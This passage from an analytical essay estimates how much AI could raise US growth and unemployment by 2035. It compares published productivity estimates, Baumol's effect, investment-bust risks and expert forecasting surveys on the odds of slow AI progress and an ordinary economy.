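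The table applies the same formula to a stall, with nine years of adoption after 2026. The inputs in the last two columns are illustrative but fall within the range that Korinek and colleagues use for 2030.

| | Acemoglu | Stall, moderate effect | Stall, large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 30% | 40% |
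| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 2.7% | 7.2% |

Output would rise by more than TFP, because firms would also buy more equipment. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by 0.7 percent and the capital stock by 2.3 percent. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so output rises by 0.7 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 1.6 percent, more than twice the gain in TFP.

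If output rose by two and a half times the gain in TFP, the moderate case would add 0.7 percentage points a year to growth and the large one 1.9. Korinek and colleagues expect the economy to grow by 2 percent a year without AI, so growth would be 2.7 percent in the moderate case and 3.9 percent in the large one, just under the 4 percent limit for an ordinary economy. The moderate case seems more likely, because the large case would require firms to use AI for three fifths of the work it can do, compared with a tenth in 2026.

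### How the published estimates compare

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large. They assumed that AI could help with 60 percent of the tasks in the economy, that half of those tasks were worth automating, and that the saving per task was 40 percent. Most of the difference comes from the larger share of work they assumed AI would do, since the larger saving per task accounts for a factor of only 1.5.

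The figures in the table for the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD come from Karger and colleagues.

| Estimate | Period | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Extra output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | 0.07 | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Six years to 2030 | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| Penn Wharton | To 2035 | – | 1.5% |
| OECD | Ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Six years to 2030 | 0.51 | 8.3% |
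| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | 0.68 | – |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Six years to 2030 | 2.1 | 32.4% |

Penn Wharton's model treats AI much like a light bulb. The gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 grows to only 3.7 percent by 2075.

In the modest scenario, AI affects 4 percent of all tasks in 2030 and makes that work 35 percent more productive. The economy grows by 2.4 percent a year and unemployment is 3.9 percent, both of which are ordinary. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 12 percent of tasks and growth reaches 5.4 percent in the year to 2030. Five years of growth at that rate would fail the working test, even though unemployment is only 4.6 percent.

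Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, and they work for or with a company that sells AI. But their model also leaves out improvements in robots, which tends to make its effects smaller and is why they stop at 2030.

### Baumol's effect

Hulten's theorem works best for small changes. If some industries become much more productive and others do not, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and limit overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

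As Lemoine (2026) explains in *Why Are Plumbers Paid More in the US?*, wages rise where productivity rises quickly, and employers in other industries then have to raise pay too or lose staff. A nursery worker may look after the same number of children as 30 years ago, but the nursery must pay her enough to keep her from taking an office job. Child care therefore gets more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

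Farming followed this pattern. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent are today, although farms produce far more food. Farming became so productive that it now has little effect on growth.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI made writing 100 times as fast, the economy might only double in size. That is the result if half the workers write and people always want essays and buildings in the same proportions:

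output = 1 / (s/g + 1 − s) = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98

Here s is the share of workers in the fast industry and g is the factor by which their productivity rises.

People sometimes use this kind of argument to dismiss AI's effect on growth altogether. The Korea Times opinion column *From AI boom to economic bust* says that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 percent of the US economy, so doubling their productivity would raise output by "only 20 percent". Spread over a decade, though, that would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US growth, nearly doubling it.

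The simple sum ignores Baumol's effect. The table shows how much the gain shrinks when buyers respond in different ways.

| How buyers respond when productivity doubles in a fifth of the economy | Rise in output | Extra growth over ten years, points a year | That fifth's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy everything in the same proportions as before | 11% | 1.1 | 11% |
| They switch somewhat to the cheaper products | 13% | 1.2 | 15% |
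| They keep spending a fifth of their money on the cheaper products | 15% | 1.4 | 20% |

The second row uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use for tasks. Even in the first row, the economy would grow by more than 3 percent a year, about as fast as in the 1990s. Baumol's effect can take away almost half the gain, but the rest is still large.

Baumol's effect matters more once the easy gains are over. If buyers always bought goods and services in the same proportions, even infinite productivity in a fifth of the economy would raise output by only 25 percent. To keep growth high, AI would have to improve the remaining industries.

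Jones (2026) uses the term "weak links" for tasks that machines cannot do. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all of them, but expects this to take decades. His article appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and the version cited here is a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来*. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper. He wrote the article before he became a paid employee of Anthropic in June 2026.

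*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops the same idea. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026), a critic who read a version from before March, says the paper implies that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040. That is about 0.3 percentage points a year, less than half the gain in the moderate case above.

A stall would leave many weak links in place. Robots would still struggle to work on building sites and in homes, and people would still do most care work. Baumol's effect would therefore be stronger in 2035 than if AI had kept improving.

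### The dispute about double-digit growth

People at AI companies often expect much faster growth. Dario Amodei, for example, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI to keep improving rapidly. Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, according to Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*.

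Moll and Imas advise readers to decide how rich they expect the country to be before choosing a growth rate. The economy would double in 15 years with growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. Normally each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are too few people to work with it. If machines can also do the people's jobs, that limit disappears, and an economy can use its output to build more of its own workforce. But for this to bring double-digit growth soon, Moll and Imas argue that five things must all be true:

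- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
- Firms invest in the extra output and someone buys it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition could fail because of the Baumol effect, or because people value some services partly for the person who provides them. The first and last conditions would almost certainly fail in a stall.

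Their own baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent, though they don't present it as a forecast. That would put the United States at or over the limit of the working test. So even two economists who reject the boldest predictions expect faster growth than usual if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, a much safer claim than the one in their article, since they would still win if growth reached 12 percent.

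Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the case for explosive growth. AI workers can be copied, so the workforce could grow as fast as companies can build chips, and rapid automation would add a burst of output. They weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth ten times as fast as today's. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu adds that growth has accelerated before, after the invention of farming and again in the Industrial Revolution. Some countries have also grown by more than 10 percent a year, but they were catching up with richer ones and could copy existing technology, which the United States cannot do.

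Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* makes the best case that explosive growth is possible despite Baumol's effect. In its model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, so explosive growth does not require automating every task. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is similar, with AI affecting 30 percent of tasks and growth of 15.4 percent.

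The speed of automation explains much of this. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks that people do with AI rises from 1.4 to 30 percent in three and a half years, and output ends up 32 percent higher than without AI. If the same gain took 15 years, it would add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth, for a total of about 4 percent.

A stall would therefore settle much of the dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, and their argument doesn't apply to systems that fall well short of that.

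### What economists expect in each scenario

When Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts, the median respondent in every group expected 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the answers for slow and moderate progress.

| AI progress by 2030 | Expected effect on US growth |
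|---|---|
| Slow | Essentially none |
| Moderate | 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points faster |
| Rapid | Growth of 3.5 percent (economists) to about 4 percent (experts as a whole) |

On these forecasts, growth would pass the working test even if AI progress were rapid. This is hard to believe unless adoption is very slow, because the rapid scenario includes AI that surpasses people at most cognitive work and robots that can help in any home or factory. The economists did mention slow adoption, along with ageing and infrastructure shortages.

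Growth forecasts may also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They put each person's answers into their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.5 percent. The surveys used different people and dates, but people asked for a growth rate may also choose a familiar one. The model could also overestimate growth.

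The growth forecast for the slow-progress scenario looks a little too low for a stall that starts from the systems of late 2026. These systems already exceed the software abilities in that scenario, and firms have barely begun to use them. Growth of 2 to 3 percent a year seems more likely, provided the financial system stays healthy.

That figure might leave out large benefits. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that GDP is a poor guide to which of two technological futures would be better to live in. An economy that grew by 2.3 percent after AI progress stalled could have better medicine than one that grew by 3 percent.

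### How much money is at stake

None of these growth estimates includes a crash. Korinek and colleagues leave out recessions and financial disruption, and they warn that either could matter in any of their scenarios.

The Korea Times column puts the cost of the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion so far, with more to come, and says that debt and high share prices are helping to pay for it. The column does not say how many years this covers, but over four years it would average $600 billion a year, or about 2 percent of US GDP, though some of the money goes to other countries. An article in the IMF's magazine (2026) suggests that data centres worldwide may need $6.7 trillion.

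Even the largest cloud companies may no longer be able to pay for further growth from their earnings. Smaller companies depended on outside money from the start.

The boom adds less to US output than companies spend on it. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, US GDP rises by only $40 million. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI spending went from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year and none of it went on imports, it would add one percentage point to growth that year, but nothing the next year if it stayed at 2 percent.

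### What a halt in investment would do

Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a pullback in AI investment to have a fairly mild effect. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that the firm's chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates it would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If AI investment is 2 percent of GDP and falls by half, and 70 percent of the lost spending would have gone on imports, US output falls by 0.3 percent.

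His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services stays strong. Data centres take years to build, so developers would have reason to finish those already under way. Technology companies have also hired relatively few people during the boom, so they would have fewer to lay off. The firm already expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, so a fall in spending would not by itself mean that AI progress had stalled.

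Brown's condition might not hold, because a stall could reduce demand. Ordinary businesses would probably keep paying for tools that work. The economist Luis Garicano says in Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that firms could automate a lot of knowledge work even if the technology stopped tomorrow. But AI developers also rent huge amounts of computing power to train their next models, partly with investors' money. If larger models no longer performed better, developers would have little reason to continue.

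A fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost construction. If AI-related shares held by American households lost an illustrative $10 trillion in value, and households cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, consumer spending would fall by $300 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP. That would be three times Shearing's estimate for the pullback. Brown also lists falling share prices as a risk to consumer spending.

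Lenders would face a different problem, because AI chips lose value quickly. Suppose a lender provides $70 million for a data centre that costs $100 million, including $60 million for chips. The tenant goes bankrupt after four years, before the owner has repaid any of the loan. By then the same money buys almost four times as much computing power, so the old chips are worth at most about $16 million. Even if the building and its power connection keep their full $40 million value, the lender loses at least about $14 million.

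Such losses become dangerous when lenders have borrowed heavily. Shearing points out that bank debt was more central to the housing crisis of the mid-2000s than it is to the AI boom. This is reassuring unless banks have lent a lot to the funds that finance data centres. The IMF warned in its October 2026 report on financial stability that weaker AI investment or profits could hurt assets linked to the industry, according to EconoTimes.

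Chip exporters would probably suffer more than the United States. Shearing names Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment that American companies import. Taiwan's economy shrank by more than 1 percent in 2001 as orders for electronics collapsed, while the US economy still grew slightly.

### The dot-com bust and the financial crisis

Two past crashes give a rough range for what could happen in the United States.

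| | Dot-com bust | 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 share index | 49% | 57% |
| Highest monthly unemployment | 6.3%, in June 2003 | 10%, in October 2009 |
| GDP growth over the five years after the boom | About 2.5% a year (2000 to 2005) | About 0.8% a year (2007 to 2012) |

The Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell by 78 percent after March 2000 and took 15 years to regain its peak. Yet the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and employers had cut about 2 percent of jobs by the summer of 2003. The Federal Reserve helped limit the damage by lowering its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent in one year.

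Output per hour kept growing quickly after the dot-com crash, because firms were still learning to use the computers and networks they had bought. The same could happen after a stall, when cheap computing power would encourage more firms to use AI. But the comparison has limits, because AI chips do not stay useful for decades as telephone cables from the 1990s did.

Shearing notes that the United States made more of its own equipment during the dot-com boom than it does now, so a similar fall in investment today would eliminate fewer American jobs. But the AI boom could be much larger by 2029 or 2030, and a crash then would do more harm than one in 2026.

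### Whether the damage would still show in 2035

The economy would probably remain ordinary after a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust. Unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for every 1 percent that output falls below its trend, according to a rule of thumb known as Okun's law. If lost investment and lower consumer spending cut output by 2 percent, unemployment would rise by about one point. For unemployment to rise from 4 to 10 percent, output would have to fall about 12 percent below trend, which would almost certainly require a banking crisis.

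The danger is greater if unemployment is already high. In the median Metaculus forecast for stagnating AI, unemployment would be between 5 and 8 percent in 2035. A recession that added two percentage points would raise it to between 7 and 10 percent, and the upper end would fail the test. This may overstate the risk, since the forecasters probably already allowed for some chance of a recession.

The effect of a stock market crash on jobs in 2035 would depend as much on when it began as on its size. Unemployment peaked about three years after share prices in the dot-com bust and about two years after them in the financial crisis. A crash that began in 2032 or 2033 would therefore raise unemployment in 2035 the most. If share prices peaked in 2028, a bust like the one in 2000 would hardly affect unemployment by 2035, but a crisis like the one in 2008 might still leave it about a percentage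 point higher.

Recovery from a crash could push measured growth above the 4 percent limit. If output were 4 percent below trend in 2030 and had fully recovered by 2035, measured growth between those years would be about 0.8 points a year higher than the underlying rate. An economy with an underlying rate of 3.5 percent would then show growth of about 4.3 percent.

Economists have found that people who graduate during a recession earn less for about ten years. So someone who left university in 2029, just after a crash, might still have lower pay in 2035, even if unemployment had long since returned to normal.

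## The probabilities forecasters give

The main surveys of experts ask how far AI will have come by 2030, when AGI will arrive and how fast the economy will grow. They don't ask whether AI will stall or whether the economy of 2035 will be ordinary, so the probability of that outcome has to be inferred from the answers to other questions. *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, calls the outcome "AI-Fizzle", a world in which AI progress stalls fairly soon but the technology still matters.

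### The odds of slow progress by 2030

The most detailed odds come from the survey of economists described earlier, which Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave odds on slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any five-day freelance software job.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
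| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts, a group that combines people from AI companies with policy researchers, gave slow progress about a 38 percent chance. On average, all four groups thought slow progress was somewhat less likely than not.

Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a 16.5 percent chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. The economists were almost as divided.

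A second survey produced lower odds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the first one, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the same questions between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Karger and colleagues compare the medians:

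| Median probability of slow progress | Economists' survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% |
| AI experts | 30% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% |
| General public | 30% | 28% |

Karger and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between the surveys. The surveys recruited different people, and most people may have answered the first before the newest AI models came out. The difference in who took part probably matters more, because LEAP's average expert had already given slow progress only a 28 percent chance in the summer of 2025, which suggests that the panel's view hardly changed as AI improved. However, that earlier question was worded differently.

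One superforecaster has published much lower odds of slow progress. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post, he reports that in February 2026 he gave LEAP probabilities of 3 percent for slow progress, 48 percent for moderate and 49 percent for rapid. He acknowledges that he was an outlier, since no other superforecaster in the economists' survey gave rapid progress such a high probability. He suspects that most participants relied too heavily on historical growth rates, and that many assumed AI progress would stall just soon enough for them to avoid making an unusual forecast. He may be right about some of them, but he is guessing at their reasons.

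### The dispute over LEAP's first question

In summer 2025, LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results that November and reported the answers as probabilities, with a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Critics objected to the scenarios and the arithmetic.

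Respondents could not choose a scenario with less than slow progress. Someone who expected AI to stop improving in 2026 had to choose a world with AI that could do half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs and robots that could load a dishwasher. One critic pointed out that even Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect such household robots until mid-2032. Calling this world "slow" could also have made people expect more progress.

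The arithmetic was a clearer mistake, because an expected share of votes equals a probability only if the panel will be unanimous. Suppose a forecaster is certain that 70 percent of the panel will choose moderate progress and 30 percent will choose slow. She answers 30 percent for slow, although she sees no chance that slow will win. Another forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an obvious stall, in which everyone would choose slow, and a 70 percent chance that nobody would. He also answers 30 percent, because that is the share he expects slow to get on average.

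One of the report's authors replied, in a personal capacity, that the panellists could understand that the "best matching" scenario also covered weaker outcomes. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that the question was never meant to measure extreme possibilities. Some respondents even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author also defended asking people to predict the panel's later verdict, because this lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on a question with no objective answer.

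The institute nevertheless corrected its report by early December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. So the first wave's 28 percent is not a probability of slow progress.

The economists' survey avoids the problem with votes, because respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of a panel of experts. But its lowest option is still slow progress, so the 38.6 percent covers everything from a complete halt to respectable progress held back by clumsy robots. The chance that AI stalls before 2030 at about its 2026 level should therefore be well below 38.6 percent. The chance of a stall at any time before 2035 could be higher, since AI could progress moderately until 2030 and stall in 2031.

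### A forecast that implies a stall

A question about METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring the odds of a stall. LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. When the survey began, the best model could reach that success rate on tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers.

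Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so each median date implies a pace of progress. The last column is calculated as if each date meant the middle of the year.

| Group | Median date | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 11 months |
| Experts | 2030 | 21 months |
| General public | 2037 | 4.6 years |

By the rule of thumb used earlier, AI has stalled if its horizon doubles at most once in three years. The typical member of the public therefore predicted a stall, probably without thinking of it that way. The typical expert predicted slow progress, and the typical superforecaster predicted faster progress that was still well below the recent pace.

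These forecasts quickly became outdated. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That model alone accounted for more than one of the 2.4 doublings. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), superforecasters and the public have underestimated recent AI progress the most.

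### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI are an indirect guide to 2035, because the economy may still need years to change even if AI can do most office work by then. If AI can't, the economy is likely to be ordinary.

The eighth wave of LEAP used a demanding definition of AGI. The system had to be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Respondents gave the probability that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the likely year if that happened.

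The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive this century. If it did arrive, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' often-quoted date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI comes this century, and they give a one-in-five chance that it does not. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2039 from 25 percent to about 20 percent (0.80 × 0.25), and the probability reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. If it rose steadily, it would be around 15 percent by the end of 2035. These figures are approximate because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

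An older survey shows how much the wording of such questions matters. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Karger and colleagues cite its best-known result, a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. But when AI Impacts asked about the automation of all *occupations*, the median date was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and some researchers may have thought that replacing a worker requires more than doing each of the worker's tasks.

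The table shows what these forecasts imply for 2035. The figure for tasks is calculated by assuming that the probability rises steadily from the researchers' 10 percent by 2027 to their 50 percent by 2047. For occupations, they give a 10 percent chance by 2037.

| Forecast | Event | Chance that it has not happened by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | About 85% |
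| AI researchers, 2023 | AI outperforms people at all tasks | About 75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI could take over all occupations | Over 90% |

All three events are extreme, which helps explain the high figures. AI could disrupt the job market long before it beat the best tenth of professionals in *every* office job. The 2023 survey is also too old to reflect coding agents.

The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, tracks an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts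 slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence in them. One revision of the model changed the date by several years, so its forecasts are too sensitive to its assumptions to establish what will happen by 2035.

AGI before 2035 would not necessarily end the ordinary economy by then. Even Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue for explosive growth, think that if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed, the odds of such growth by 2100 are only about even.

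### How large AI's effect will be by 2040

LEAP has also asked respondents to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of past technologies. The question covers every outcome, including disappointing ones, and uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

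In spring 2026, experts on average gave level 8 a 35 percent chance, level 9 24 percent and level 10 11 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave the remaining 30 percent to AI being no more important than credit cards, and superforecasters gave that outcome about 34 percent. Both groups had raised their forecasts since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

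The 30 percent is close to LEAP's odds of slow progress. This makes LEAP's odds a little more believable, because the question that produced the 30 percent doesn't force respondents who expect a stall to choose an answer describing an advanced AI system. But the two figures measure different things, since AI could stall and still have a large effect by 2040 as firms adopt it.

The scale also allows a rough estimate of the odds of an ordinary economy. Most American families still lived on wages as the country adopted electricity, so an effect of that size could leave the economy ordinary. Experts gave a 65 percent chance to level 8 or below. The chance of an ordinary economy in 2035 should be higher, because a technology as important as agriculture could still be in its early years then.

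### From slow progress to an ordinary economy

An ordinary economy is much more likely than slow progress, because it can also occur when AI improves quickly. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth below 4 percent, and their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6 percent. AI would assist with 24 percent of working hours in that scenario, compared with 8 percent in the slow one.

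The economists' odds for the three scenarios can be combined with the chance of an ordinary economy in each. Nobody has surveyed those chances, so the ones here are illustrations: 98 percent if progress is slow, leaving a small risk of a very deep recession, 90 percent if it is moderate and 60 percent if it is rapid. The overall chance is then:

0.386 × 0.98 + 0.474 × 0.90 + 0.140 × 0.60 = 0.89

The slow scenario contributes 0.38 of the 0.89, the moderate one 0.43 and the rapid one 0.08. Since the slow scenario makes up less than half of the total, someone can be confident that 2035 will look familiar without expecting AI progress to be slow.

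The result depends heavily on the invented chances of an ordinary economy under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The top of each column in the table lists these three chances in that order. LEAP's medians add up to 95 percent, so the calculation scales them up to 100.

| Whose scenario odds | 0.98, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.75, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 89% | 76% | 65% |
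| Superforecasters | 90% | 78% | 67% |
| Economists in LEAP, February 2026 | 86% | 71% | 57% |
| The superforecaster who gave slow progress 3% | 76% | 54% | 36% |

Using the superforecasters' odds instead of the economists' barely changes the answer, and using LEAP's odds lowers it by 3 to 8 points. Keeping the economists' odds but assuming stronger economic effects lowers it by as much as 24 points. Only someone as confident of fast progress as the lone superforecaster would get a very different answer by changing the scenario odds alone.

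His true estimate must be lower than any in the bottom row. He expected the US economy to grow by 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, with only a 10 percent chance of growth below 11 percent. He also expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s, whether progress before 2030 was moderate or rapid.

The 89 percent chance of an ordinary economy is too high for 2035, even if the invented chances are right, because the scenarios describe 2030. AI that is mediocre in 2030 could improve quickly afterwards, and powerful AI would have five more years to spread. If a quarter of the slow worlds became like the moderate scenario by the early 2030s, and a quarter of the moderate worlds became like the rapid one, the chance would fall to 85 percent. It would fall further if firms used the extra years to adopt AI much more widely.

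### What the growth forecasts imply

The surveys make it possible to check this result without making up any probabilities. Respondents gave a median forecast for GDP growth and a 90th percentile, meaning a rate they saw only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. For the five years to 2030, the typical economist in the first survey put the 90th percentile at exactly 4 percent, the limit for an ordinary economy, and so saw a 10 percent chance of growth above that limit.

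For other groups, a bell curve gives an approximate answer:

chance of growth above 4% = 1 − Φ(1.28 × (4 − m) / (q − m))

Here m is the median forecast, q is the 90th percentile and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Group | Median and 90th percentile, first survey | Chance of growth above 4% | Median and 90th percentile, LEAP | Chance of growth above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
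| Economists | 2.5%, 4.0% | 10% | 2.5%, 5.0% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, 4.4% | 16% | 2.5%, 5.1% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 4.0% | 10% | 2.5%, 4.4% | 16% |
| Computer scientists | – | – | 3.0%, 5.8% | 32% |
| General public | 2.4%, 3.9% | 9% | 2.5%, 5.2% | 24% |

The economists' median forecast was the same in both surveys, and Karger and colleagues found little difference between the surveys' economic forecasts. But LEAP's economists gave about twice as high a chance of growth above 4 percent as the other survey's economists did. The medians don't show this difference, which matters more for the ordinary economy than the median does.

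These forecasts cover growth up to 2030, and the working test covers the five years after that. Economists in the first survey were less certain about the late 2040s, and the same formula gives a 22 percent chance of growth above 4 percent for that period. LEAP's economists gave about 32 percent. The probability for the early 2030s should fall between the figures for the period up to 2030 and those for the late 2040s, probably closer to the former.

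Unemployment adds a smaller risk. Economists expected a rate of about 5 percent in 2030, and their answers imply a chance of only a few percent that it will exceed 10 percent. Together, the economists' forecasts suggest a roughly 70 to 85 percent chance of an ordinary economy in 2035, compared with 89 percent in the first calculation. LEAP's computer scientists would put it lower, probably below 70 percent.

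The forecasts also provide a check on the invented 60 percent chance of staying within the limit in the rapid scenario. Economists in the first survey gave a median growth forecast of 3.3 percent for that scenario and a 90th percentile of 5.5 percent, which implies about a two-in-three chance that growth stays within the limit. Allowing for unemployment, 60 percent is close to their view. Computer scientists expected growth of 5 percent in the same scenario, with a 10 percent chance of less than 2.5 percent. Their answers imply only a 30 percent chance of staying within the limit, as in the middle column of the earlier table.

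### Disagreement about effects and disagreement about pace

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this and concluded the opposite.

They fitted a probability curve to each respondent's growth forecasts, combined the curves and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. They had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the future as a whole, so they treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. For economists' forecasts of growth in the five years to 2030, the parts were:

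| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the scenarios' probabilities and how much they matter | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

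An invented example in the paper shows how the result could have been different. Forecaster A gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. A's average forecast is 4.4 percent and B's is about 2.8 percent, mostly because they disagree about the pace of AI. The difference between the scenarios accounts for 89 percent of the total spread in this example, but only 5 percent in the economists' real answers.

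The 0.3 percent figure is small even though economists disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60 percent. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them think even rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. An economist who raised the odds of rapid progress from 10 to 30 percent would therefore expect growth to be only about 0.2 points higher. If AI's effects turn out to be much larger than economists think, the pace of progress will matter much more than this calculation suggests.

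Another problem is that the slow and moderate scenarios are merged, so two economists who disagree about which is more likely appear in the table to disagree about AI's effects. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, at 2 percent for slow progress and 2.6 percent for moderate progress. A rough calculation suggests that the merging accounts for one or two points of the 16.1 percent, so it does not overturn the result.

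Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent disagreement about economics could come from forecasters picturing different machines, since each scenario combines software with robots. The written answers suggest this was a limited problem, because forecasters who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in software than in robots.

The survey also included few people with the most extreme expectations, so Cunningham could still be right about the argument between economists and the leaders of AI companies, even if he is wrong about the argument among economists.

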